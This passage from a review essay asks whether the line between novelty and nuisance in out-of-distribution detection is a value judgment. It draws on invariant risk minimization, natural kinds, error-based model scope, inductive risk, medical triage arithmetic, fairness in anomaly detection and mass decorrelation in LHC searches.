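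The method requires developers to know the nuisance, but they don't always have to label it by hand. Using the outer border of each Waterbirds picture as a substitute for its background worked about as well as exact labels. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) instead ask developers to specify which features matter. Their method corrupts those features, for example by destroying the shape of a cow while leaving the grass. If a model can still predict "cow", it must be relying largely on nuisances, and its predictions can be used to correct the training of another model. If the corruption is incomplete, the method could treat part of the cow as a nuisance.

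Later methods for this problem add unrelated images to the training data, change the training procedure or adjust the model after training, according to the review in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### Describing the nuisance in words

Models such as CLIP allow users to name a nuisance instead of labelling it in every picture. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, developed a method called LAFT that does this without further training. To ignore colour, a user supplies phrases that differ in colour, such as "a red digit" and "a green digit". LAFT subtracts CLIP's features for these phrases from one another. What the phrases have in common mostly cancels, so the differences mainly reflect colour. LAFT finds the main directions c₁, c₂ and so on among these differences, and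 removes them from the features v of each picture:

v′ = v − sum over k of ⟨v, c_k⟩ c_k

The term ⟨v, c_k⟩ measures how far v extends in direction c_k. Suppose a red 3 has the features (3, 4) and a green 3 has (−1, 4), with colour as the first direction. Removing the colour component leaves both with the features (0, 4), so a nearest-neighbour detector can no longer tell them apart.

LAFT can also keep only the directions that a user names, rather than remove them. Yun and colleagues tested both instructions on digits, with red digits from 0 to 4 as training data. The detector had to flag digits from 5 to 9 and accept digits from 0 to 4 in any colour. On Waterbirds, the training pictures showed waterbirds against water, and the detector had to flag landbirds on either background.

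| Instruction | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 82.3% |
| Ignore colour or background | 97.4% | 84.8% |
| Keep only digit or kind of bird | 98.5% | 95.6% |

Ignoring the nuisance worked well for the digits, which varied mainly in shape and colour, but hardly helped with the birds. Adding training pictures of waterbirds over land raised the AUROC only to 83.0%, so the background was probably not the main obstacle. Photographs of birds differ in many other ways, and removing one nuisance leaves the rest. Keeping only the relevant directions removes all the nuisances at once, but the user must know what kind of difference to look for. A detector designed to distinguish only kinds of bird might miss an injured bird of a familiar kind.

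Users also need to anticipate how a nuisance will vary. When the phrases for the digits named only red, the colour in the training pictures, the AUROC was 94.5%. Adding green and blue raised it to 97.2%. Yun and colleagues say LAFT is not intended for users without knowledge or preferences, or for identifying relevant attributes automatically.

Designers can also compare written descriptions instead of images. In *VID-AD* (Nakata, 2026), a model describes each picture, and a detector checks the descriptions for violations of rules, such as the wrong number of pieces of fruit. A description that gives only the number and type of fruit leaves out the background and image quality, so the detector is less sensitive to both. The approach works less well when the model describes an important relation, such as the relative lengths of sticks, inconsistently across pictures.

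A detector that accepts written instructions may not follow them. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, tested three industrial detectors that take both images and text. They asked each detector to inspect one part of an object, such as the grey wire in a cable. In one version of the test, all the normal pictures were free of defects. The other version also counted objects as normal if their only defects were in other parts, since the detector should have ignored those defects. The table shows the AUROC for instructions that named a single part.

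| Detector | Normal pictures have no defects | Normal pictures may have defects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 90.3% | 66.3% |
| LogSAD | 97.6% | 73.0% |
| AA-CLIP | 79.1% | 64.7% |

In the first version, a detector could succeed by flagging any defect, and the large drops suggest that this is mostly what the detectors did. The wording of the prompt also had little effect. AnomalyGPT had an AUROC of 97.4% on a standard test with each of four prompts, and this changed only when the researchers removed the object's name, which lowered it to 82.6%. Samele and colleagues conclude that a prompt "cannot tell it what to ignore".

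They don't regard this as an inherent limit of language, because in these detectors the instruction has little or no influence on the final decision about the whole image. When they changed LogSAD to ignore areas outside the named part, the drop between the two versions shrank from 24.6 points to 8.5. But the change often hid the relevant defects too, and the AUROC in the second version fell to 65.1%. When the instruction covered three parts, however, the change raised the AUROC in the second version from 91.8% to 95.0%.

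The study left out general-purpose vision-language models because they don't produce maps of defect locations, so it doesn't show how well those models would follow the same instructions. For specialised detectors, Samele and colleagues suggest training on images in which defects outside the named part count as normal. Someone would then have to label which defects to ignore for each instruction.

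## Could causes, natural categories or model errors draw the line?

In every method described so far, people choose the labels, augmentations or phrases that determine what a detector ignores. Three proposals would use facts instead of human choice to decide what to ignore. Causal relations might separate an animal from its background, living things might already fall into natural kinds, or a model's errors might show which changes it can handle.

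### Causes and invariance

Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It may learn to label anything on a green background as a cow, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy that uses photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second.

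For simplicity, suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that in each country camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A picture with grass shows a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, while a cow-shaped animal is a cow in both. On the causal proposal, a nuisance is a feature whose link to the label changes between environments, meaning sets of data collected under different conditions. Grass is therefore a nuisance and the animal's shape is not. Puli and colleagues base their definition of a nuisance on the same idea.

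The idea comes from causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other parts of the system change, provided nothing interferes with the variable itself. The method tests every possible set of candidate causes to see whether the set's relation to the target is the same in all environments, and keeps only the candidates that appear in every set that passes. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that everything it keeps is a real cause. In one gene-knockout dataset, a gene's activity varied more under the interventions than without them. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

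Testing sets of pixels in this way would be hopeless, because no single pixel causes anything to be a cow. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead learns a representation φ of the picture and a classifier w that uses it:

minimise the sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ φ), where w must be the best classifier for φ in every e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. If φ keeps only the background, the best classifier gives "cow" a probability of 80% for a grass background in the first country and 90% in the second. No single classifier w is best in both countries, so the constraint excludes this φ. If φ keeps the animal's shape, one classifier is best in both.

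The cows are an easy case. Arjovsky notes in his thesis that shape predicts the label perfectly and grass does not, so ordinary training would rely on shape if it had unlimited data from a single country. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) similarly observes that if only 80% of cow pictures contain grass, grass cannot be what "cow" means.

A second environment matters more when the labels are unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and labelled them by whether the digit was below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape agreed with the label only 75% of the time. Colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and was 17.1% accurate in the test. A model trained with IRM reached 66.9%, while a model that ignores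 colour can reach at most 75%.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives this approach a philosophical defence. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. For example, the length of a moving object depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events does not, so the interval has the better claim to be a feature of the world. If a cow's shape likewise stays the same under all admissible transformations and its background does not, the background is a nuisance whether or not anybody is interested in cows.

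### Who supplies the label and the environments?

If we label the same photographs "grass" or "sand" instead of "cow" or "camel", IRM would discard the animal's shape, even though the photographs, countries and causal history are unchanged. A picture of a cow shows grass 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, so the link between the animal's shape and the label now varies by country. The look of the ground now has the stable link to the label.

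Even with a fixed label, the stable relation may be a fact about people. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that most image classification predicts human annotations, which annotators produce by looking at the picture. If so, how annotators use the word "cow" is what stays constant between countries. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result. That label comes from the patient's tissue, so there is a much stronger case that nature draws the line.

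The environments are harder to do without. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that one pooled dataset can come from two different causal histories. In the first, a digit's shape always agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour always agrees 85% of the time, and shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. If the environments are mixed in equal parts, both histories give the same frequencies:

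| Features that agree with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Colour is the nuisance in the first history and shape in the second, but nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the two histories. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data have this problem in general. This extends the earlier impossibility results to labelled data, since every example here has a label.

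Some methods try to infer the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) does so with a reference model, and its guarantee assumes that this model relies only on the nuisance. That is a reasonable guess for coloured digits, where ordinary training relies mostly on colour. Lin and colleagues tested it on digits generated by each history.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
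|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method that received the true environments worked in both cases. This information is often easy to get, since a time or location recorded with each picture may be enough. Such a record describes how the data was collected, so this result gives little support to the strong version of the thesis. It does support the weak version, because the record is information from outside the images.

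Developers cannot divide the data however they like, either. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, and dividing by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation. According to Peters and colleagues, a division is safe if it uses a variable that the target does not affect, such as one fixed before the target. Many divisions are safe in this sense, and they can give different results. For example, if 80% of cows stood on grass in both countries, grass would pass the test. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who says there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and he acknowledges that people mostly make this choice today. He suggests that language models could propose environments, but notes that those environments could not expose errors shared by the model's whole training corpus.

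A variable that never changes in training is the hardest case. With a single environment, the method of Peters and colleagues identifies no causes. If every training photograph of a cow or camel was taken by day, a classifier that labels every dark picture a camel satisfies IRM's constraint as well as one that ignores darkness. More environments help only if they differ in the right ways. For linear models with d input features, IRM's guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent directions it keeps. With ten features and a rank of two, that means more than 13 environments, though Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in practice.

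Whether a variable is a nuisance also depends on where the model will be used. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) points out that developers usually lack the causal knowledge to identify a single invariant model and are left with a set of candidates. In its example, a symptom improves predictions in a new setting if the mechanism behind it is unchanged there, but has to be left out if the mechanism shifts.

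IRM has also been less reliable than its theory suggests. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified version of the coloured digits in which shape agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. The ideal form of IRM had a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. The linear form, on which the practical algorithm is based, had a loss of 0.38 even with unlimited data. Lopez-Paz himself describes the evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training as limited. These are failures of a method, and a better algorithm might avoid them.

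Invariant prediction has a further limitation for novelty detection, whichever algorithm is used. It does not encourage a classifier to keep a feature such as leg length, which helped to identify the wolf but had no link to the labels "dog" and "cat" in any environment. Once somebody has chosen the labels and recorded where the pictures came from, comparing environments can expose a nuisance that nobody suspected and narrow the choice of nuisance variables considerably, but only for the classes already named.

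### Natural kinds

If nature came divided into categories, developers could take their labels from it. The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the most influential modern account of such categories in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991). On his view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Dogs have similar skulls, gaits, digestion and social behaviour because they share ancestors and interbreed. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog.

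Boyd's account gives a reason for the unequal weights that the ugly duckling theorem showed to be necessary, because a mechanism connects the properties of dogs but not the members of "wolf or teacup". It also classifies several of the five pictures plausibly, placing a dog at night and a dog of an unseen breed in the familiar kind and woven cloth outside it.

The wolf is a less clear case, because dogs descend from wolves and the two can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Zoologists disagree on whether the dog is a subspecies of the grey wolf or a separate species. The account also applies to animals rather than pictures, so it gives no basis for deciding whether a detector should accept a sketch of a dog or a photograph of a toy one.

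John Dupré had already raised a more general problem in *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981). Botanists at the time placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but hardly any cook or gardener would call an onion a lily. Dupré argued that the cook's grouping is as real as the botanist's. He called his position promiscuous realism. Things really do resemble and differ from one another, but in so many ways that several classifications of the same things are equally real, and our purposes decide which one we use.

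Suppose a detector is trained on photographs of cabbage white caterpillars, which eat cabbage leaves. It is then given pictures of an adult cabbage white, which drinks nectar, and a cabbage moth caterpillar, which also eats cabbage.

| New picture | Grouped by species | Grouped by damage to the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Adult cabbage white | Familiar | New |
| Cabbage moth caterpillar | New | Familiar |

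A butterfly surveyor needs to group insects by species, while a farmer needs to group them by life stage. Both groupings rest on mechanisms of the sort Boyd described. Descent and interbreeding hold a species together, and the hormones that control metamorphosis give caterpillars of different species similar bodies and habits. Neither the surveyor nor the farmer invented these similarities, and either could be wrong about which insects share them. But no further fact about the insects makes one grouping the right one for a detector. Boyd accepted something close to this in later work, where he held that a kind is natural relative to the disciplines whose explanations and predictions depend on it.

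### Would different learners find the same categories?

In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that a wide range of learners, including humans and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, which could reduce the number of candidates. He reasoned that most details of a system have no effect on anything far away. The position of each molecule in a tyre has no lasting effect on the car, but the air pressure does, so any learner that predicts the car's behaviour would find the concept of pressure useful.

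Wentworth and David Lorell later made a version of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2023). Take two photographs of the same animal, X₁ and X₂. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Either photograph is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose another learner agrees about the probabilities of the photographs but uses a different summary, M, which also meets the first condition. Λ can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Given M, the two photographs are independent, so the results can always agree only if they are constant once M is known. Λ can therefore be recovered from M, however strange the other learner's concepts are.

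This limits what learners can disagree about, and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's values. However, Λ has to include everything the two photographs share. If both show a black dog, they share its colour as well as its species, so "dog" alone fails the first condition. If both were taken on the same dark night, Λ includes the darkness too. Pairing each night photograph with a daylight one removes the lighting from Λ, much as augmentation does in the theorem about content and style. The theorem about Λ therefore identifies what a set of observations has in common, but somebody still has to decide which observations to compare.

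The experiment by Vaze and colleagues gives some evidence of convergence, because two networks with different training both grouped generated objects by shape far more accurately than by colour. Both had learned from photographs that people took and selected, which may explain part of the agreement. Even perfect agreement would not make colour a nuisance variable for a paint shop. If Wentworth is right, a designer can ignore arbitrary concepts such as "wolf or teacup", but still has to choose from a manageable list of concepts such as "dog", "animal", "black" and "dark".

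### Model errors

A different approach avoids asking what kind of thing a picture shows. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should flag an input exactly when the deployed classifier gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had made much the same proposal. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

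scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω is an oracle that gives the true answer for every input. An input is out-of-model-scope if the model's answer differs from the oracle's. The wolf is always out of scope for the dog-and-cat classifier, because neither "dog" nor "cat" is correct. The sketch of a dog is out of scope only if the classifier calls it a cat.

Guérin and colleagues argue that the usual definition leaves too much to the person who builds the test. As they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step marks where the pictures leave the training distribution, and only the training pictures certainly belong to it. By contrast, anyone with labelled test data can count errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopted the error-based definition for this reason.

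Drawing the line by model errors also settles whether a detector should flag sketches of known classes, as Hsu and colleagues wanted, or accept them, as Yang, Zhou and Liu did. Averly and Chao point out that flagging every sketch makes sense if the classifier gets them all wrong, and accepting every sketch makes sense if it gets them all right. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, getting some altered images of ImageNet classes right and others wrong.

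| Classifier | Sketches | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 24.1% | 36.2% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 network | 35.5% | 60.6% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 59.6% | 87.7% |

No single label for the whole dataset suits both models. A detector that rejected every rendition would discard most of the large CLIP model's correct answers, while one that accepted every rendition would let through the conventional network's errors on nearly two thirds of them.

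The change of definition affects which detectors look best. Averly and Chao found that maximum softmax probability was generally the best at separating correct from incorrect answers on both ordinary and altered images of known classes, but no method was consistently best on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues (2023) also found that a simple softmax score performed best overall in their large comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. The failure-detection results on ImageNet-OOD are consistent with these findings.

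The proposal is practical, and probably the right one for someone who wants a warning before a mistake, but it still requires a choice of labels because the oracle depends on them. The answer "dog" for a wolf is wrong if the class means dogs and right if it means canines. Averly and Chao note that one could treat style and class together as the label. Calling a sketch a "photograph of a dog" would then be an error. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog in an extremely overexposed picture is still a dog, and their definition can be applied only after the oracle has given an answer.

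Calling an answer wrong also requires a loss, a rule for how bad each answer is. Both papers count every misclassification equally, so confusing two breeds of hound is as bad as confusing a hound with a truck. When the output is a number, someone must set a tolerance. Suppose an aircraft's landing system places the edge of a runway four metres from its true position. The image is within the model's scope if the tolerance is five metres, but outside it if the tolerance is three. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the scope as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate".

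Errors are also a poor guide to what is unfamiliar. Even a training picture counts as out-of-scope if the model misclassifies it, while an unfamiliar input counts as within scope if the model classifies it correctly. If the dog-and-cat classifier can't tell crude doodles of dogs from crude doodles of cats and guesses at random, it will be right about half the time. About half of the doodles will then count as within scope, although they are no more familiar to the model than the rest. The classifier will also correctly answer "dog" for a dog with a disease that no vet has seen before, so that picture will count as within scope too.

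One response is to look inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats an input as out-of-scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features its output has been shown to rely on, even if the output is confident. This could flag a lucky guess about a doodle. It might miss the diseased dog, which may have all the usual features of a dog plus an extra one, and someone must still decide which internal features are relevant to the task.

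Another response is to use different definitions for different purposes. In 2022, Guérin and colleagues called OOD detection only a proxy for detecting errors. The 2026 paper by Dario and colleagues, which Guérin co-wrote, keeps three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is operating in the conditions engineers designed it for, another checks for departures from the training data, and a third checks for signs that the model is failing.

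These monitors can disagree about the same input, and so can the proposals based on causes, natural categories and model errors. A cow on a beach is an ordinary cow by descent, and comparing data from two countries can show that the background is a nuisance variable. But if the classifier labels the cow a camel, the error-based proposal counts the image as out-of-scope. Someone searching for unknown species would consider an alarm a mistake, but someone using the classifier to count cattle would want one.

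## Is the choice of nuisance variables a value judgment?

Someone searching for unknown species and someone counting cattle can agree on every fact about a cow on a beach and still disagree about whether it should trigger an alarm. Cases like this suggest an argument for the strong version of the thesis, according to which values determine where the line between novelty and nuisance falls:

1. The data is compatible with several lines between novelty and nuisance.
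2. Detectors that follow different lines make different errors.
3. These errors fall on different people or frustrate different purposes.
4. Choosing between the lines requires weighing the errors against one another.

If all four premises are true, choosing a line is a value judgment.

The first premise has the best support. Unlabelled data do not determine whether a blue square or a red triangle is more novel, and labelled pictures of dogs leave open whether the class is "dog" or "animal". Causal relations and natural kinds reduce the number of reasonable ways to separate semantic from nuisance variables, but somebody still has to supply a label or a purpose.

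The second and third premises are true of many applications but not all. For example, a model that reads medical scans and ignores patients' ages will behave the same as one that doesn't if all the patients are similar in age to those in the training data. Errors on a benchmark of small photographs don't directly harm anyone.

The fourth premise is the most contentious, because people often choose nuisance variables without weighing anything. A developer who reuses ImageNet's dog classes may never consider the consequences of a false alarm about an unfamiliar breed.

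### Inductive risk

There is a similar argument in the philosophy of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

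Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with the term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Toxicologists need a standard of statistical significance to decide whether the exposed rats have more tumours than the others. With a given test and number of rats, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation at industry's expense, while missed effects leave the public exposed.

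Choosing a nuisance variable carries the same kind of risk. Developers who treat age as a nuisance variable for a model that reads scans are in effect accepting the hypothesis that the model is accurate enough for patients of any age. How accurate it needs to be depends on the consequences of misreading a scan.

Rudner's argument also helps with the developer who never weighed anything. He left what goes through scientists' minds to sociology and psychology, and claimed that a proper account of scientific method has to include value judgments, whether or not scientists notice making them. The fourth premise is more plausible if read the same way. Developers can choose a line out of habit, but to justify it to someone who suffers from its errors, they have to compare those errors with the ones another line would produce.

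### A child's scan and a model trained on adults

In their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) sort the ways a scan can differ from the training data. They class a new patient group, such as a different age range, as a covariate shift, because it does not change the disease or organ that the model has to identify.

But they also give a child's chest X-ray as an example of an out-of-distribution input for a model trained on adults, and by their definition a detector should flag large covariate shifts. Calling age a covariate therefore does not settle whether the detector should ignore it. They recommend including varied patient groups in the training data, which would help, but a hospital may have to use a model that someone else has already trained.

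Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on adults' chest X-rays, and 100 of its next 1,000 scans show children. If the detector treats age as a nuisance, it accepts the children's scans and the model's diagnosis stands. If it treats age as a sign of novelty, it flags them and a radiologist reads them instead. If the model would misdiagnose 12% of the children and the radiologist 4% (all numbers here are invented), flagging the scans reduces the number of misdiagnosed children from 12 to four but requires 100 extra readings.

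To compare the two, let c be the number of extra readings that would be as bad as one misdiagnosis. Measured in readings, the expected costs are

accept: 12c

flag: 100 + 4c

| One misdiagnosis is as bad as | Cost of accepting | Cost of flagging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 extra readings | 60 | 120 | Accept |
| 12.5 extra readings | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| 30 extra readings | 360 | 220 | Flag |

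The preferred choice changes at c = 12.5. Most people would probably say that misdiagnosing a child is far worse than 12.5 extra readings, and would flag the scans. But if the radiologist also serves the emergency department, each extra reading might delay treatment for an adult with a stroke. Flagging the scans would then shift some of the risk from the children to the patients who have to wait.

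Whether flagging is better depends on facts about error rates as well as on c. The break-even value of c is one divided by the difference between the model's error rate and the radiologist's, here 1/(0.12 − 0.04) = 12.5. If the model misdiagnosed only 5% of children, flagging would be better only if c exceeded 100. If the model made no more mistakes than the radiologist, accepting would be better whatever the value of c.

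Even the arithmetic includes an ethical assumption. It adds the harm to children and the delays to adults into one total, which assumes that many small delays can outweigh one serious misdiagnosis. Someone who rejects that assumption might flag every child's scan even when c is below 12.5. The calculation also treats all misdiagnoses as equally bad, although missing pneumonia is usually worse than prescribing antibiotics to a healthy child.

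### Can a detector leave the decision to its users?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's assumption that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A verdict of safe or unsafe could therefore be wrong for one of them, so the scientist should report the probability and let each decide.

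Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and that accepting hypotheses involves value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. However, he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

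A detector can often follow Jeffrey's advice. Suppose it reports the probability p that the model's diagnosis is wrong. With a radiologist who misdiagnoses 4% of patients, a hospital should flag a scan when

(p − 0.04) × c > 1

A hospital with c = 30 flags scans when p is above about 7.3%, and one with c = 5 flags them when p is above 24%. If the detector gives p = 12% for children's scans, the first hospital flags them and the second accepts them. The developers don't need to know either hospital's priorities.

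This no longer works if the representation has discarded the relevant variable. Suppose the developers trained the model so that its features contain no information about age, and the model misdiagnoses 3% of adults. Among the 1,000 scans, it makes 27 mistakes on adults and 12 on children, which is 3.9% overall. If nothing else in the features separates risky scans from safe ones, the detector can do no better than report a 3.9% chance of error for every scan.

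That figure is correct on average, but it is below 7.3%, so the hospital with c = 30 accepts all the scans. Its cost for the children is 360 instead of 220. Changing the threshold does not help, because the detector gives children and adults the same score and so flags either all of them or none. The developers have made the decision for the hospital, though they may not have meant to, since ordinary training on class labels can also discard variables.

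Douglas describes a similar problem in a study of dioxin that Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers three times, for the original study, in 1980 and in 1990, and reached different tumour counts each time. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that evaluation. Regulators who see only a tumour count can weigh public health against the cost of regulation, but they cannot tell how the pathologists treated borderline slides. Douglas argues that scientists take risks of this kind at stages that decision-makers never see, so scientists cannot leave all the weighing to decision-makers.

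In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments. She thinks Rudner's argument is flawed as he stated it, and strengthens it partly by generalising his assumption about the form scientists' reports must take.

A defender of Jeffrey could say that developers should discard less. Hospitals usually have each patient's age on record, so they could send children's scans to a radiologist even if the model's features don't include age. Developers could also report a separate score for each kind of difference. Both measures would help, but only with variables that somebody had thought to keep.

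Keeping everything would not fully solve the problem either. Jeffrey's scientist assigned a probability to a definite hypothesis, that the vaccine contained no active virus. "This scan is new" becomes a definite hypothesis only when somebody says which differences count. "The model's diagnosis is wrong" is more definite, but using it makes failure detection the goal.

### Protected attributes and jet mass

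Developers sometimes tell a detector to ignore a variable even though it makes some people statistically unusual. In *Red PANDA*'s traffic example, no woman in the training videos drove a bus, but the operator declared gender a nuisance variable.

Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that look for unusual faces in collections of portraits. In an earlier experiment on pictures of celebrities, 11 of the 32 most normal portraits were of men, compared with 20 of the 32 most abnormal. People of colour were also heavily over-represented among the most abnormal portraits. To compare groups, Livanos and Davidson divided the rate at which a detector flagged a group's members by the rate for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. They inverted any ratio below 1.

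More than 70% of the reported ratios were below 1.2, but some disparities were much larger. On one set of celebrity portraits, an autoencoder-based detector flagged people with beards over three times as often as people without. A different detector had a ratio of only 1.27 on the same pictures, so the disparity depended on the method as well as the data.

One likely cause is that some groups are rare in the data. Livanos and Davidson note that African Americans made up less than 15% of the pictures in the celebrity example, and a network with limited capacity learns to encode common faces better than rare ones. A detector that flags rare faces is therefore working as designed. The moral objection is that an alarm may lead to extra scrutiny, and that developers who use the detector to clean a dataset may remove the group from the data that trains their next model. This objection gives developers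 a reason to exclude an attribute even though it does make a picture unusual.

However, ignoring group membership does not always benefit the group. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) describes fair machine learning as making models "fair or invariant regarding specific variables". In the hospital example, making the detector invariant to age prevents it from protecting children, whose error rate is four times that of adults. Concern for a group can therefore be a reason either to ignore a variable or to keep it.

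Particle physicists also remove a variable from their detectors, but for a different reason. If a new particle at the Large Hadron Collider decayed into jets, which are narrow sprays of other particles, the collisions that produced it would cluster around a particular mass. Physicists therefore look for a bump in a distribution of masses that otherwise falls smoothly. Ordinary collisions vastly outnumber any that produce a new particle, so physicists can first use a detector to filter out collisions that look ordinary. But if the detector's score depends on mass, the filter can create a bump even when there is no new particle.

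Suppose that three neighbouring mass ranges contain 12,000, 10,000 and 8,000 ordinary collisions. A detector that keeps 1% of each leaves 120, 100 and 80, which is still a smooth decline. If it instead keeps 1.5% of the middle range, it leaves 120, 150 and 80. A count expected to be about 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the middle count is five standard deviations too high. Physicists usually require an excess of that size to claim a discovery, but here the detector's uneven selection produces it without any new particle.

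Some detectors are particularly prone to this. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains that certain methods train a network to distinguish collisions inside a chosen mass range from collisions outside it. The network may then learn to recognise the range. According to *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), giving such a network the momentum of each jet would be enough to cause this problem.

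Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, used simulated collisions to measure the effect. With an idealised detector, adding the angular distance between the two jets, a feature that correlates with mass, increased the distortion more than tenfold. In one version of their remedy, a second network is trained to predict from the detector's features whether a collision lies below or above the mass range under study, and the features are adjusted to make that prediction fail. The method substantially reduced the distortion and mostly preserved the detector's ability to find new particles.

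*Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method that Zhang and Ranganath used on Waterbirds, with jet mass instead of the background as the nuisance variable. It treated jets from top quarks as novel. One version of the detector had an AUROC of 88.4%, close to a standard autoencoder's 88.1%, and reduced a measure of distortion from 0.255 to 0.118. The detector also learned from more kinds of known jet than the autoencoder did, which may explain part of the result.

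These physicists' whole search depends on mass. Gandrakota and colleagues call it a "search feature" instead of a nuisance variable, partly to avoid confusion with the nuisance parameters of statistics. They keep it out of the detector so that they can use it in the test that follows.

They also point out that the same condition appears in research on fairness. A common remedy in physics is to set a separate threshold for each mass range so that the false-alarm rate is the same in all of them. If we replace mass with a protected attribute, this becomes the fairness criterion known as equal opportunity. The mathematics is identical, so we cannot infer from it whether developers imposed the condition for the sake of justice or to avoid a false discovery.

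Physicists still have to weigh errors. Benne and colleagues minimise

loss = detection loss + λ × mass-prediction loss

while training the features to make the second term larger. If λ is too small, false bumps may remain, and if it is too large, training may remove evidence of a real particle. Patel and Dorigo (2026), in *Learning the Standard Model Manifold*, likewise say that they designed their detector for robustness and physical consistency and not for the greatest possible separation between new and ordinary collisions. But the errors in question are false and missed discoveries, so the values at stake are mostly epistemic, meaning that they concern knowledge.

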